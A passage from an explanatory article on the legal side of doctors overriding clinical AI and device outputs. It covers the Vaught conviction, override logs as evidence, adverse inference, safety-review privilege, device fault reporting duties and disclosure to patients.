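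Prosecutors called the override reckless and argued that Vaught had overlooked obvious warning signs before giving the drug. On 25 March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of reckless homicide, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Former VUMC nurse RaDonda Vaught found guilty for death of patient* (2022). She received three years of probation and lost her nursing licence. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death* reports that she now gives speeches about hospital safety and automation.

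*Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, an Institute for Safe Medication Practices analysis published by ECRI, says the jury never got a full account of the hospital's part in the error. Staff could bring up a paralysing drug on the medication cabinet by typing just two letters, and they couldn't search brand and generic names at the same time. If the cabinet had required three letters, Vaught probably wouldn't have taken out the wrong drug, according to KFF Health News.

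Vaught fits Elish's description only in part. She had no control over the cabinet's search function, but she could have read the label on the vial. The verdict sets no precedent for doctors who override AI, and criminal charges for a medical error are rare. But the verdict does show that following a common practice may not protect someone when it goes wrong. A hospital that relies on overrides to keep work moving should either fix the cause or formally approve the practice and add a safeguard.

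### What a log can prove

An override log can prove what the software displayed, which version was running, who opened the result and when somebody changed it. It can also support a doctor's defence. The radiologist in Penn State's scenario could show she read the scan before the flag only if the system had saved her first reading with a timestamp.

A log can't prove whether anyone thought carefully. A lawyer may call a doctor careless if the log shows she had a scan open for 20 seconds, but the reviewers in Aberdeen found three cancers in checks of 30 seconds or less. A log also can't show that a doctor who accepted an output agreed with it, since she may never have looked.

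A court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have counted against the party responsible for keeping it. Berz describes two English cases. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to draw the inference against a defendant who didn't produce a telephone log but had no duty to keep it. Berz expects similar reasoning to apply to AI, particularly where a rule requires the hospital to keep logs and the missing record concerns the error in dispute.

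A patient in England usually has three years to sue after learning of an injury. If Ashby deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under the EU rules, it might avoid an adverse inference but lose the record that could have cleared its doctor.

American federal courts are stricter about drawing such an inference from lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Most malpractice cases go to state courts, which have their own rules.

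### Safety reviews and honest reasons

People who review overrides need to write frankly, but they may not if a patient's lawyer can read their reviews. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of errors to a registered patient safety organisation, and in most circumstances courts can't force them to disclose that work. Many states also protect doctors' reviews of each other's care.

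The federal protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records, and a hospital can't hide a fact by copying it into a safety report. A court could still obtain Dr Pryce's entry correcting the woman's heart tracing. An auditor's later opinion that Dr Addis should have checked the label could be protected if the hospital had prepared it within its safety-reporting system. State law can narrow the protection further. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that hospitals couldn't use the federal Act to withhold reports that state law required.

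Fear of disclosure can also distort the log. A doctor who is unsure about a flag may pick "output wrong" because "unsure" would look bad in court. Telling staff that their reasons are secret would be dishonest, since many can be disclosed. The hospital can tell staff which records a court may see, limit the override entry to facts and clinical reasons, and leave self-criticism for the protected review. An honest note of doubt may also help the doctor, because English courts look for an explanation when a doctor departs from accepted guidance.

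### Reporting a fault to the manufacturer and the regulator

American hospitals must report to the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death or serious injury. They must also report deaths to the FDA. These rules, in 21 CFR Part 803, count user error as a possible contribution, so a hospital must report even if a doctor should have caught the device's error.

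The hospital has no such duty if nobody suffers serious harm, so when a doctor corrects a dangerous label in time, the law doesn't require the hospital to report it. Under these rules, Ashby could have overridden pacemaker labels for months without having to tell anyone. Ashby should still report the fault voluntarily, because once the manufacturer knows about a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, it must tell the FDA within 30 days.

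In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents with medical devices within 15 days, or within ten if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. British staff can report device problems to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. Software that isn't legally a medical device, such as a general-purpose language model, may fall outside these schemes. In that case, the hospital should report problems directly to the supplier, and its contract should require the supplier to reply.

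### What to tell the patient

In England, healthcare organisations have a legal duty of candour. If an unintended incident in a patient's care appears to have caused moderate or severe harm, or could still do so, the organisation must tell the patient promptly, give a truthful account, apologise and follow up in writing. An apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence. In the United States, disclosure duties come from state laws, accreditation standards and professional ethics, and states differ on whether a patient can use an apology in court.

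The woman who received one unnecessary dose of apixaban probably suffered too little harm to trigger the English legal duty. Doctors are still expected to be open with her under their professional guidance, and she may read the changed result online before anyone calls. Dr Pryce should tell her that software misread her tracing and that a doctor relied on that reading, because blaming only the software would be misleading. Dr Pryce should also tell her that she received one dose of a blood thinner, what the repeat tracing showed, which symptoms to watch for and whom to call.

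Doctors don't need to tell patients about every override. Ashby's radiologists dismiss 55 false bleeding flags a month, and telling all those patients would mostly cause worry. But the thyroid patient has a real choice between a biopsy and watching the nodule, so her doctor should tell her that the software disagrees, explain the reasons for thinking the nodule is a cyst, and set out the risks of each option. Berz cautions that patients can't reasonably settle a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm, so the doctor still has to make a recommendation. If the software is known to work less well for patients like her, Berz thinks the doctor may have to disclose that risk too.
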